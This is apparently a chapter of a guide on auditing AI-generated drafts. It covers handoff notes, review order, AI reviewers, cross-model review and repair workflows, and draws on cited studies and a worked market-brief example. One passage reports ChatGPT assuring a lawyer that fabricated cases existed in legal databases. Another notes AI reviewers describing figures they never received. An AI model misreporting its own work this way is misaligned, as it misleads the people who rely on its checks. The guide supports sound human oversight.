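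| What the reviewer worked from | Share of listed problems found (%) |
|---|---|
| Code only | 23.0 |
| Code and full log | 25.9 |
| Code first, then the full log | 27.1 |
| Useful parts that the reviewer picked from the log, then the code | 27.8 |
| Code and the messages from the log | 29.0 |
| Specific questions drawn from the log, then the code | 30.4 |

The full log alone helped reviewers least, and they opened only about 10% of its text. The messages alone helped more. Reviewers who had them found more problems than those who saw only the code, and wrote slightly fewer comments (1,890 against 1,945 in total), so they weren't just guessing more often. Luo and colleagues don't report how many comments were wrong.

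The comparison is flawed because reviewers who saw only the code had no description of the task, while everyone else could find the original request in the log. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from knowing what the code was meant to do, which a prompter can state in two sentences without sending any log.

A log can help even when it's wrong. In one case, an agent adding a feature to a data conversion program wrote in its log that users' own conversion rules would still work. The reviewer tested this with a rule that should always produce 999, but the new feature ignored the rule and produced 1. The false claim had given the reviewer something specific to test. Similarly, if the market brief's conversation includes a remark that all the figures are quarterly, that would be a good reason to check the periods.

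### Reading the draft before the conversation

An auditor who reads the conversation first may adopt the prompter's view of the draft, just as a nurse who hears the dose before checking it may be swayed by what they heard. To avoid this, the auditor can check the draft using only the intent and the sources, write down the findings, and then read the conversation.

The experiment with AI reviewers only weakly supports reading the code before the log. Reviewers that did so performed slightly better than those that simply had both, but slightly worse than those that picked out the useful parts of the log first. People probably have more to gain from a fresh start than AI reviewers do, because a colleague's answer easily influences a second check.

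The evidence better supports doing both kinds of review. In one agent's code, which had 355 listed problems, reviewers using questions from the log found 129 and reviewers using only the code found 99. The first group missed 28 of those 99, so the two reviews together found 157, or 44%. Two reviews of the same kind would also have found somewhat different problems, so not all of the improvement comes from the different information.

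For a long conversation, the prompter can send only the prompts and the AI system's explanations, or write a short list of questions that came up. The AI reviewers took longer with questions (a median of about three to seven minutes per review, compared with about two for code alone), but they found 40.4% of the problems that had made the code fail its tests, compared with 22.9% with code alone. Only 51 of the 882 problems were of this kind. The prompter should also remove anything confidential that the auditor has no right to see.

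### Telling the auditor that AI wrote it

Wilner blamed the Ellis George partner for putting colleagues at risk by hiding where the research came from. Reviewers think they check a draft more carefully when they know a machine wrote it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% of practitioners said they require more evidence for AI-written code, and 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change because of remaining doubts, compared with 19.4% for human-written code.

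Those findings are self-reports, but *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), an experiment in PNAS Nexus, measured behavior. In it, 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed one student exercise already graded 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers four were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what grade the work deserved.

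When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points away from the fair grade, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from an AI system. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no clear difference (1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI system).

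The AI label made teachers less willing to correct one kind of error and had no detectable effect on the other. Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and attribute much of the effect to how able teachers thought the AI grader was. I'm wary of that explanation because teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both cases and answered these questions only after grading.

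The label mattered less than the grade itself. Even with a checklist, teachers on average left about half or more of the three-point error in place, regardless of who they thought had given the grade. Real drafts don't come with a checklist, so an auditor has more reason to work out their own answer before looking at the draft's.

Experiments with programmers have also had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe one in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes labelled as human or AI work, and the label had no clear effect. In another, with 28 participants, those who knew the code came from an AI system did more of some kinds of checking and performed better. Jarmak adds that labelling a change does not by itself verify it, and that reviewers may stop noticing labels once nearly every change carries one.

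A warning may work better than a label. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with help from an AI system that made mistakes. Of those who had been warned about errors, 93% later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others.

The prompter should disclose the use of AI so the auditor knows which errors to expect. A human researcher may misquote a case but rarely invents one, so the K&L Gates associate had little reason to wonder whether the cases cited by a respected partner existed. The most useful disclosure would have been that the citations came from an AI tool and nobody had looked them up.

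### Polished drafts

An AI draft usually looks finished, whatever its label. Atlassian, a teamwork software company, tested how this affects reviewers by asking 903 knowledge workers to evaluate a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two planted flaws. It recommended a self-help website but had no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests.

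Participants read a rough version, a version polished by AI, or the polished version with the label "Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback. Readers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely than readers of the rough one to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback, although they spent 62% more time on the review. If these percentages are relative and, for example, 50% of the rough version's readers flagged the first flaw, then 39% of the unlabelled polished version's readers did.

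According to Atlassian, the label and the request almost entirely removed the effect. The share of readers who considered the draft highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and readers became as willing to criticise it as the rough version. They still gave the author credit for effort (69% rated it high, against 64% without the label). Atlassian doesn't separate the label from the request, so either one might account for most of the change.

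The polish had the most effect on people under 30 and entry-level employees, whose detection rates fell steeply. It made no meaningful difference to managers or people aged 46 and over, which is a reason to prefer senior auditors. In the grading experiment, too, the AI label had a clear effect only on teachers under 51, though the difference between the age groups was uncertain.

Atlassian ran and published this experiment itself, and used an AI model to classify the participants' written answers. The result is plausible, and acting on it takes almost no effort. But "Early Draft" would be misleading on a brief that the prompter considers finished. The prompter could make the same request accurately by writing "AI draft, not yet audited. Please tell me what's wrong with it."

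### The prompter's first check

The prompter is responsible for reviewing the AI system's output before asking the auditor to criticize it. LLVM requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated material before asking anyone else to, and to be able to answer questions about it. Under its "golden rule", the project should gain more from a contribution than reviewers spend on checking it. The policy calls contributions that fail this test "extractive" because the sender saves effort by using up someone else's. Reviewers can reply with a standard message asking for further justification instead of explaining every fault.

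The same thing happens in offices, where researchers use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance the task. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports a survey of 1,150 US desk workers that the coaching company ran with Stanford's Social Media Lab in September 2025. Forty percent said they had received workslop in the previous month, and each instance took about two hours to deal with. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53% admit to sending it at least sometimes.

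BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people (4,000 affected employees × 12 months × $186). Most of that probably isn't due to AI. AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* quotes a BetterUp researcher saying the two hours is only about 20 minutes more than the work would have taken if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, the extra cost is nearer to $1.5 million a year. All these figures rest on employees' own estimates, and BetterUp sells services to companies that want to fix the problem.

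The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that 40% of workslop comes from colleagues at the same level and 16% goes from managers to their staff. A junior auditor may find it hard to refuse a manager, and so may need explicit permission to send back a draft the manager hasn't checked.

Before handing over the draft, the prompter should read all of it, confirm that it answers the client's question and that its sources exist, and remove anything they can't explain. This first check doesn't have to duplicate the audit, and the prompter can do it faster than anyone else. An error that the prompter leaves for the auditor takes up both people's time, because the auditor has to describe it and the prompter has to read the description before fixing it.

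### A handoff note for the market brief

An auditor who knows that a reliable colleague has already checked the figures may search less carefully. But saying nothing about the checks is also risky, because in Lacey silence led everyone to assume that the checking was done. One solution is to divide the note in two and put what the prompter has checked in the second part. The auditor reads the first part before starting, and the second only after writing down some findings. If there isn't time to check everything, the auditor should read both parts at the start and begin with what nobody has checked.

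The first part might read:

| Read before you start | |
|---|---|
| Status | AI draft, not yet audited. Please tell me what's wrong with it. |
| Intent | The client wants to know which of these three companies is in the best shape. The brief gives revenue, net income and operating margin for the quarter ending June 30, 2026. Margins follow standard accounting rules, not the companies' "adjusted" versions. |
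| Sources | The three quarterly filings and the client's email, all attached. The AI system had the same documents. |
| What the AI system produced | All nine figures and all the text except the last paragraph, which I wrote. |
| What I need from you | Look up all nine figures in the filings as if nobody had checked them. Then tell me where the reasoning is weak, including whether we're answering the right question. |
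| Time | I've agreed an hour with your manager. The client expects the brief on Thursday, so please send me your findings by Wednesday noon. Call me if anything is unclear. |

And the second:

| Open after you've written down your findings | |
|---|---|
| What I checked | I compared the three revenue figures with the filings. Company B's covered six months, so I replaced it with the quarterly figure. Nobody has checked net income or the margins. |
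| What I doubt | The draft attributes Company A's growth to new stores, and I couldn't find that in the filing. Company C makes most of its sales in December, so a summer quarter may be the wrong period. I haven't asked the client about this. |
| The conversation | My prompts and the AI system's explanations are attached. Its first version used adjusted margins and I asked for standard ones. Please make sure none of the adjusted figures came back in later versions. |

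## Carrying out the audit with checking tools

The auditor of the market brief has the draft, the three filings, the first part of the handoff note and an hour. Someone who just reads from the top may use up the hour on whatever comes first, and will mostly notice what sounds odd. A fixed procedure puts the time where it matters:

1. **Restate the intent.** Before reading the draft, the auditor writes down in one sentence what the work is for, then lists what a good answer would have to cover. Sending the sentence to the prompter takes a minute and may expose a misunderstanding.
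2. **List the checkable claims.** The auditor splits the draft into statements that a source or a calculation could prove wrong. "A solid quarter" isn't one. "Revenue grew 8% because of new stores" is two.
3. **Rank them by what each would cost if wrong.** If two would cost about the same, the quicker one to check goes first.
4. **Trace each claim to its source.** It helps to write the claim as a question ("Company B's quarterly revenue?") and answer it from the filing before looking back at the draft's number.
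5. **Recompute the figures.** The auditor works out totals, growth rates and ratios from the numbers in the source.
6. **Look for omissions.** The auditor compares the draft with the list from step 1.
7. **Record the findings.** Each claim gets a verdict (confirmed, wrong or unsettled) and the page that supports it.

The list in step 1 has to come before the draft, because people who have read a finished draft tend to check only what's in it. When people verified Claude's data extraction for systematic reviews, most of the errors they missed were omissions.

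### Three claims in the market brief

Suppose the brief makes these claims (all the figures are invented):

- Company C had the highest operating margin of the three, at 14.2%.
- Company A's revenue grew 8% because it opened new stores.
- Company B's revenue for the quarter was $412 million.

The client wants to know which company is in the best shape, so the auditor starts with the margin. Company C's income statement shows operating income of $96 million on revenue of $800 million, a margin of 12.0% (96 ÷ 800). The draft's 14.2% also appears in the filing, many pages later, but it excludes $17.6 million of restructuring costs: (96 + 17.6) ÷ 800 = 14.2%. The handoff note asked for margins under standard accounting rules, so the draft is wrong, though an auditor who only searched the filing for "14.2%" would have passed the claim. Company A's margin is 12.9%, so the correction also moves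 Company C out of first place.

Company A's revenue did grow 8%, but the filing also shows that sales at stores open for at least a year grew 7%, so new stores can explain only about one of the eight percentage points. No sentence in the filing contradicts the draft. The auditor found the error by asking which number would differ if new stores had caused the growth.

The claim about Company B is correct. The filing's three-month column shows $412 million, and the previous quarter's report shows $398 million. Together they equal the $810 million in the six-month column.

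The auditor checks for omissions last. The list from step 1 included debt and the time of year, and the brief covers neither. Company B has to repay a large loan in the spring, and Company C makes most of its sales in December. The prompter didn't ask for either topic, so the auditor records them as questions about the intent.

A good entry in the record lets someone else repeat the check in a minute. For example, an entry might read, "The draft lists Company C's operating margin as 14.2%. From the income statement on page 4, it is 96 ÷ 800 = 12.0%. The draft used the adjusted figure on page 31. Correcting it changes the ranking."

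### Source and citation checks

Software can speed up step 4. A citation checker looks up each cited case or article in a database, or searches the source for a quoted passage and displays it beside the claim. It is good at catching fabrications, such as the nonexistent cases in the Lacey brief, but it can easily pass a misdescribed real case, or a real number from the wrong column, as Nandula's program often did.

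Checking a citation requires a database or document outside the conversation. Gordon and colleagues describe a lawyer who had ChatGPT write a legal motion, then asked it whether the cases were real. It replied that they "can be found in reputable legal databases". The cases could not be found there, and the judge fined the lawyer. The first of the paper's ten design principles is therefore not to rely on the language model alone to audit its own work.

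### Tests and static analysis

Code has the advantage that an auditor can run it. A test runs the program on an input whose correct output is already known. Static analysis examines the code without running it, to find problems such as unused variables, mismatched types and patterns that often cause security holes.

Static analysis and tests can both miss a bug. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted errors in small programs, including a program that converts ordinary numbers into other notations. The faulty version used base 8 for hexadecimal, which is base 16. Static analysis would probably miss the error, because the code is still valid. A test that converts 5 would miss it too, because 5 is written the same way in both bases. A test that converts 255 would catch it, because the program returns 377 instead of FF.

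A test can only catch errors that show up on the inputs somebody chose. If the AI system that wrote the code also wrote the tests, it may have built the same misunderstanding into both. An auditor with little time can read the test inputs and add one or two missing ones, such as a zero, a blank or a very large number.

### Spreadsheet inspection

Spreadsheet users often can't read the code behind an AI-generated column. Gordon and colleagues describe ColDeco, a Microsoft Research prototype that gives these users two ways to check the column.

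The first is *helper columns*. ColDeco breaks the generated calculation into intermediate steps and can add each one to the table as its own column, with a plain-language description. In the paper's example, a program is meant to build an abbreviation from each person's first, middle and last initials. One helper column contains the first two initials joined together, so the user can see whether the calculation is correct up to that point.

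ColDeco also groups rows by how the program behaves on them. The example has two groups, one in which the program produces an abbreviation and one in which it wrongly produces a missing value. The user can look at a row or two from each group instead of scrolling through the whole table.

Grouping doesn't help when a formula is wrong in the same way on every row, but a description in words might. Another tool in the paper translates generated code back into steps that the user can edit. Given the request "calculate average monthly sales", it shows that the new column is the sales column divided by 12. Someone whose table covers only six months can see the mistake without reading any code. The paper explains how both tools work but gives no figures for how many errors people catch with them.

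### Highlighting uncertain passages

A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that it produces. A tool can colour the passages where these probabilities are lowest. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI search tool coloured measurements by confidence, which helped people spot wrong information faster.

Highlighting misses confident errors. Company C's adjusted margin would probably not stand out, because the AI system copied it correctly from a real page. An auditor may also take a lack of colour as approval. The amount of colour may depend heavily on how the system is set up, as the confidence scores that Yorke tested did. It is therefore safer to use highlighting to choose what to check first than to decide when to stop checking.

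### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads the draft and lists possible problems. It can flag weak reasoning and omissions as well as wrong figures, so it covers more than the other tools, but many of its comments aren't worth acting on.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares ChatGPT's comments with those of human reviewers on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the improvements that the human reviewers had suggested. It also raised many others, about 40% of which pointed to something meaningful. The human reviewers hadn't listed everything wrong with the code, so the 10% doesn't measure the share of all problems that ChatGPT found. Still, a team that replaced its human reviewers with ChatGPT would have missed nearly everything they noticed, and even as a supplement, more than half of ChatGPT's additional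 comments would have had to be discarded. Developers in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) complained of irrelevant, incorrect and wordy reviews, although the prompt had asked for fewer than 50 words.

A checking tool's instructions affect how many errors it catches. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and had two open models review them. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to compare the numbers in the abstract with the results and the claims about figures with the figures themselves.

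Both models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to what a current one would catch, but the failures are still worth knowing about. With the ordinary request, neither model ever flagged a reversed trend, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" when the tables showed it improving. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the model had never received. An auditor should therefore give an AI reviewer the list of claims from step 2 and ask for the evidence on each, which also makes an invented check easier to spot.

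### Reviewing in a new session

The easiest way to get an AI review is to ask for one in the conversation that produced the draft. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tests whether it's better to open a new session and give the model only the finished work. The idea is that a model that can see the whole conversation will tend to defend what it wrote, much as a prompter might.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. In the table, F1 combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error, and is high only when both shares are high.

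| What the reviewing session had | Errors found (%) | Findings that matched (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work only, new session | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Whole conversation, same session | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Request and finished work, new session | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Whole conversation and a first review, same session | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The first version of the paper reported that reviewing in a new session with only the finished work beat all three alternatives, but a later version withdrew most of that claim. The original test used only the first run, in which the new session scored 37.2% and a single review in the same session scored 25.7%. In the second run the order reversed, with 25.0% for the new session and 28.6% for the same-session review. Song also excluded one of the same-session runs because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script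 that had written the result files, so nobody could confirm that they came from the model.

Reviewing in a new session worked better than reviewing a second time in the same session (*p* = 0.004), but its advantage over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). So a prompter who has already asked the AI system to check its work should open a new session rather than ask again.

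The low scores are partly due to the marking. A program matched findings to planted errors by location and keywords, and it counted real but unplanted errors as false alarms. Reviewers also couldn't get credit for noticing that the work answered the wrong question, because all the errors were in the work itself. A session that gets only the market brief might find that the margin is wrong, but it can't detect that the client may need a full year of sales.

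### Reviewing with a different model

A new session of the same model has the same training and may have the same blind spots. In a follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026), Song gave the same 30 pieces of work to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model reviewed them with and without the original request. With the four earlier conditions, that made ten conditions and 900 review sessions.

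A different model, working as the only reviewer, was not clearly better than Claude in a new session. Given only the finished work, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1% and Claude had 28.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.0%. Adding the original request barely changed GPT-5.4's score (32.3%).

The stronger result is about pairs of reviews. The table counts the planted errors that at least one of two reviews found, both based only on the finished work. GPT-5.4 failed to complete one review, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews excludes that piece of work and its five errors.

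| Two reviews by | Errors found | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 | 42.7 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 | 52.4 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 29 pieces | 82 of 145 | 56.6 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 together clearly beat two Claude reviews. But they did not significantly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews, so much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The table gives the best results for the first two pairs. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on which runs are combined, two Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7% of the planted errors, and Claude with GPT-5.4 found 44.7% to 56.7%.

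The two models were also not independent. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, but 35 of these were the same, so together they found 85. Independent reviewers with the same totals would have found about 96. Both models missed 65 of the 150 errors, which is the paper's strongest reason for keeping a human auditor.

The results for each type of work may matter more than the average. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 with the request scored 42.1% and Claude in a new session scored 24.5%, and every condition with a different model beat every condition with Claude. On code, Claude scored higher, 40.7% to 37.2%. Song didn't test these differences for significance. All the work was in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the keyword matching may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Still, another developer's model is a reasonable, inexpensive choice for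 a document such as the market brief.

A reviewing model can wrongly report that something doesn't exist. Of 1,995 findings by the other models that matched no planted error, 136 made this claim about a real feature or tool, perhaps because the reviewing model's training data didn't include it. A reviewing model trained before the June quarter could make the same mistake about a product that Company A launched in May. The auditor should look up any such claim before passing it on.

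### Adding several AI reviewers

A firm might consider running five AI reviewers if one helps. The best evidence on how much they would repeat each other comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could read the manuscript, the supplementary files and any code, and could make up to five criticisms per paper.

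The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers were wrong more often (82% to 86% of their criticisms were correct, against 92% for the best human), but their correct criticisms tended to matter more.

To measure overlap, Kim and colleagues compared each criticism with every criticism from the same paper's other reviewers. They counted a match when both criticisms made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. They used GPT-5.4 to do the matching and adjusted the percentages for its error rate on a human-labelled sample.

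| Reviewers | Pairs that made the same criticism (%) |
|---|---|
| Two AI reviewers | 20.9 |
| Two human reviewers | 3.4 |
| One human and one AI reviewer | 5.1 |

The overlap figures, 20.9% for AI reviews and 3.4% for human reviews, are shares of all possible pairs of criticisms. AI reviews averaged about four criticisms, so two of them make roughly 18 pairs, and 20.9% of those is nearly four matches, or almost the whole of each list. Human reviews averaged about nine criticisms, so two of them make nearly 80 pairs, and 3.4% of those is between two and three matches. By this rough calculation, AI reviewers repeat each other about three times as much as human reviewers do, which is still a large difference, though smaller than the sixfold gap between the percentages.

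One AI reviewer made 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as a second human did (25.8%). Three AI reviewers together made 46.3%, compared with about 61% if their coverage had been independent. The first AI reviewer therefore adds more than the next two combined. Because AI reviewers often agree with each other, three of them objecting to the same sentence in a brief shouldn't count as three independent votes.

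The three AI reviewers came from three different developers, which limits how much switching models can be expected to help. In Song's follow-up, two sessions of the same model shared 52% to 62% of the errors they found, while Claude and the other developers' models shared 37% to 46%. A person's findings would probably overlap even less with a model's.

Asking one reviewer for a longer list of criticisms may be more efficient than adding reviewers. Kim and colleagues also built an automatic test of criticisms, based on the scientists' ratings. GPT-5.4 raised 26.6% of the good points human reviewers made when it was limited to five criticisms per paper, and 42.3% when it was limited to 15. The share of its criticisms that passed the test didn't fall (93.8% with a limit of five, 95.5% with a limit of 15).

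The scientists' comments also suggest which AI findings to distrust. The most common complaint was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in the field. One criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that laboratories at CERN normally keep internal. The AI reviewers also often reported something as missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in its data, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. But the AI reviewers did tedious work that people skip, such as comparing a paper's equations with its code. About a quarter of their criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and 81.8% of those were correct.

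### Whether the auditor or the tool goes first

Reading the AI reviewer's findings first seems efficient, because the auditor can go straight to the likely errors. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish car-software company tried one tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. Most preferred having the review at the start, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

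Preference is a weak guide to accuracy, and the experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives a reason for caution. In it, 29 developers did 72 reviews of programs containing planted problems. They did some without help and started others from either a GPT-4 review or a review that the researchers had written to identify every planted problem and presented as automatic.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review first | Complete review first |
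|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median, %) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Different lines commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time (minutes) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

GPT-4's reviews already identified 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who started with them found very few more. They focused on the lines GPT-4 had commented on, while developers without help looked at more varied parts of the code. The GPT-4 group reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

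Starting with the AI review didn't save time either. People who did so took longer, though the differences could be due to chance. Even the complete review didn't save time, presumably because people still had to read and check each comment. GPT-4 is old, and a better AI reviewer would leave fewer problems for people to miss. Tufano and colleagues recommend reading the AI review only after doing one's own, though they didn't test that order.

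*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) did vary the order, in an experiment on online shopping. The researchers showed 278 people four products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews, and randomized whether the summary or the reviews came first. They had rewritten some summaries to reverse their meaning, so that summary and reviews sometimes conflicted.

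The AI summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. People also underestimated the summary. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had moved their opinion more than the reviews did in about 28%.

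Shoppers weren't looking for errors, and there was no right answer about a dog lead. But the result suggests that an auditor who sees a tool's verdict first can recover from its influence by reading the source. The danger is greatest when the verdict makes opening the filing seem unnecessary. The auditor can't rely on feeling sceptical, because people often don't notice the influence.

AI suggestions also sway experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI system's estimate and then gave a final one. On average they moved about half of the way (0.51) towards the AI system's estimate, so an expert who first estimated 40% and then saw 60% would typically finish near 50%. They moved further under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the expert and the AI system are about equally accurate and their errors are independent. An auditor checking a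 revenue figure has no reason to compromise, because the correct figure can be looked up in the filing.

AI advice can also make auditors less likely to give the "unsettled" verdict from step 7. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which, with no money at stake, people declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When people with AI advice were paid for accuracy, they still declined only 7% of the time. An auditor who can't find support for a claim should report that, and is more likely to do so before seeing a tool's confident answer.

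Taken together, this evidence favours a sequence of four steps:

1. The auditor appraises the draft and writes down the findings.
2. An AI reviewer appraises it separately, in a new session that doesn't include the auditor's findings.
3. The auditor compares the two lists.
4. A person rules on each difference by going back to the source.

No experiment here compares the whole sequence with its reverse on AI-generated drafts. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Ioannidis and Hemkens, 2024) gives some idea of how much work the last step involves. The study combined a human rater's appraisals of medical research with those of 2024 language models, and deferred some items. On a checklist of how well a study reports its methods and results, accuracy was 89% to 96%, with about a quarter to a third of items deferred. On a more complex judgement about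 trial design, accuracy was only 80% to 86%, even with more than 70% deferred. The sequence therefore suits questions like "Does this figure match the filing?" better than "Which company is in the best shape?", where the two lists may differ on almost everything.

The comparison in step 3 also can't reveal an error that both the auditor and the AI reviewer missed, or a correct claim that both rejected. If an error in a claim would have serious consequences, it's worth checking the source again even when the lists match.

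When the auditor runs a tool matters less if the tool gives no verdict. The auditor can use a program from the start if it only opens the filing at the income statement or adds helper columns to a spreadsheet, because the auditor still has to make the judgement. A failed test is also safe to see early, since the auditor can run it again, but a page of passed tests may discourage a closer look.

The prompter can also use an AI reviewer before the handoff. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that a programmer work through an AI reviewer's suggestions until it makes no more, making every change by hand. A named person then decides whether the code also needs a human review. In paired review, the prompter can fix what the AI reviewer found and put its comments in the second part of the handoff note. The auditor then starts with a cleaner draft and hasn't yet seen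 the tool's comments.

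## Repair, sign-off and responsibility

The auditor of the market brief has found a wrong margin for Company C, a wrong explanation of Company A's growth, and two omissions that may matter to the client. Somebody has to repair the brief, check the repair and decide whether the brief can go out.

### Who should make the repair

The auditor could fix the wrong margin fastest, because they already have the filing open at the right page and only need to type "12.0%". But the correction also moves Company C out of first place, so the ranking and the recommendation have to change too. If the auditor rewrites the recommendation, nobody else has checked it.

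The prompter is usually a better choice than the auditor to make repairs. The prompter knows the client and can decide whether the brief should mention debt, and the auditor stays free to check the result. But the prompter may do just enough to make the complaint go away.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants' lawyers told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations and invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer, who had used an AI tool to revise the brief, filed a corrected version the next day. The judge, Will (2026), found that the correction removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. One of them cited a 2002 decision for the idea that fiduciaries nearly always have financial interests aligned with the organisations they serve, but that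 decision is about spending company money on oneself and doesn't contain the idea.

If an auditor reports only that a quotation isn't in the case, the prompter can answer the complaint by deleting the quotation marks. A finding is harder to dismiss if it also states what the source does support, as the auditor's entry on the margin did.

The prompter or the auditor can also ask the AI system to make the repair. This is convenient when a change affects several sentences, as the new ranking does, but the system may alter correct sentences or bring back the adjusted margins. It helps to give the system the finding and the source, tell it which sentences it may change, and compare the old and new versions with software that marks every difference.

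An auditor who re-prompts the AI has decided what the new text should say and will tend to read it as its co-author, so someone else should check the change. The original prompter can do this, swapping roles with the auditor for those sentences.

Checking repairs takes much less time than a second full audit because the auditor knows where to look. In the earlier example of a draft with 20 errors, an auditor who catches 60% of them finds 12 and leaves 8. If one repair in ten fails or adds a new error, the draft still contains 9.2 errors on average. Checking the 12 repaired passages could remove most of the extra 1.2. The auditor also has to check anything that depends on a repair, such as a recommendation that relied on the old margin.

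A repair is useless if the old version goes out. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* discusses a Florida appeal in which a lawyer told the court about finding invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removing them and preparing a corrected version. The court still received the uncorrected draft.

### Find-Fix-Verify

The Find-Fix-Verify scheme that Gordon and colleagues mention is a procedure for separating repair from checking. It comes from Soylent, an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent passages to paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2015) explain that they needed the scheme because, as a rule of thumb, about 30% of the results they got from open-ended editing tasks were poor. Given a paragraph full of mistakes, one worker corrected only the spelling of "comradeship",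 probably because it was the only word the browser had underlined. Another, asked to reword a phrase, supplied a long string of synonyms. Some workers added errors, such as calling the novel *Of Mice and Men* a movie.

The scheme has three stages:

1. **Find.** About ten workers each mark at least one passage that needs attention. Soylent keeps the passages that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers each rewrite a marked passage. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the sentences that contain the problem.
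3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers vote on the rewrites, which appear in random order. Nobody who wrote a rewrite for that paragraph may vote.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the proofreading version on five texts in which they had identified 49 errors. The workers found 33 of the 49 (67%) and fixed 29 (59%). Word's grammar checker found 15. Together, Word and the workers found 40, so they mostly caught different errors.

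Of the 62 different corrections that workers suggested, 28 were ungrammatical. Since 29 of the 33 errors still ended up with a good correction, the voters must have rejected many bad ones. Bernstein and colleagues take this as a sign that people are much better at verifying text than at writing it. Having several rewrites to choose from probably helped too. If each suggestion independently has a 45% chance of being bad, the chance that all three are bad is about 9%. The test also had no comparison group in which the same people found and fixed errors, so we can't tell how much separating those tasks helped.

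All four errors that workers found but failed to fix were in passages with at least one other error, and the workers had fixed only the more noticeable one. An auditor can guard against this by listing each finding separately, even when two concern the same sentence. Kittur, whose commentary introduces the paper, points out that quality can also suffer when a change affects a large area or several related passages. The correction to Company C's margin is a small example.

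The scheme needs only two people. Soylent explicitly barred only those who wrote a rewrite from voting on it, so the person who found an error can also verify its repair. In paired review, the auditor finds the error, the prompter fixes it and the auditor verifies the fix.

### Approval rules on GitHub

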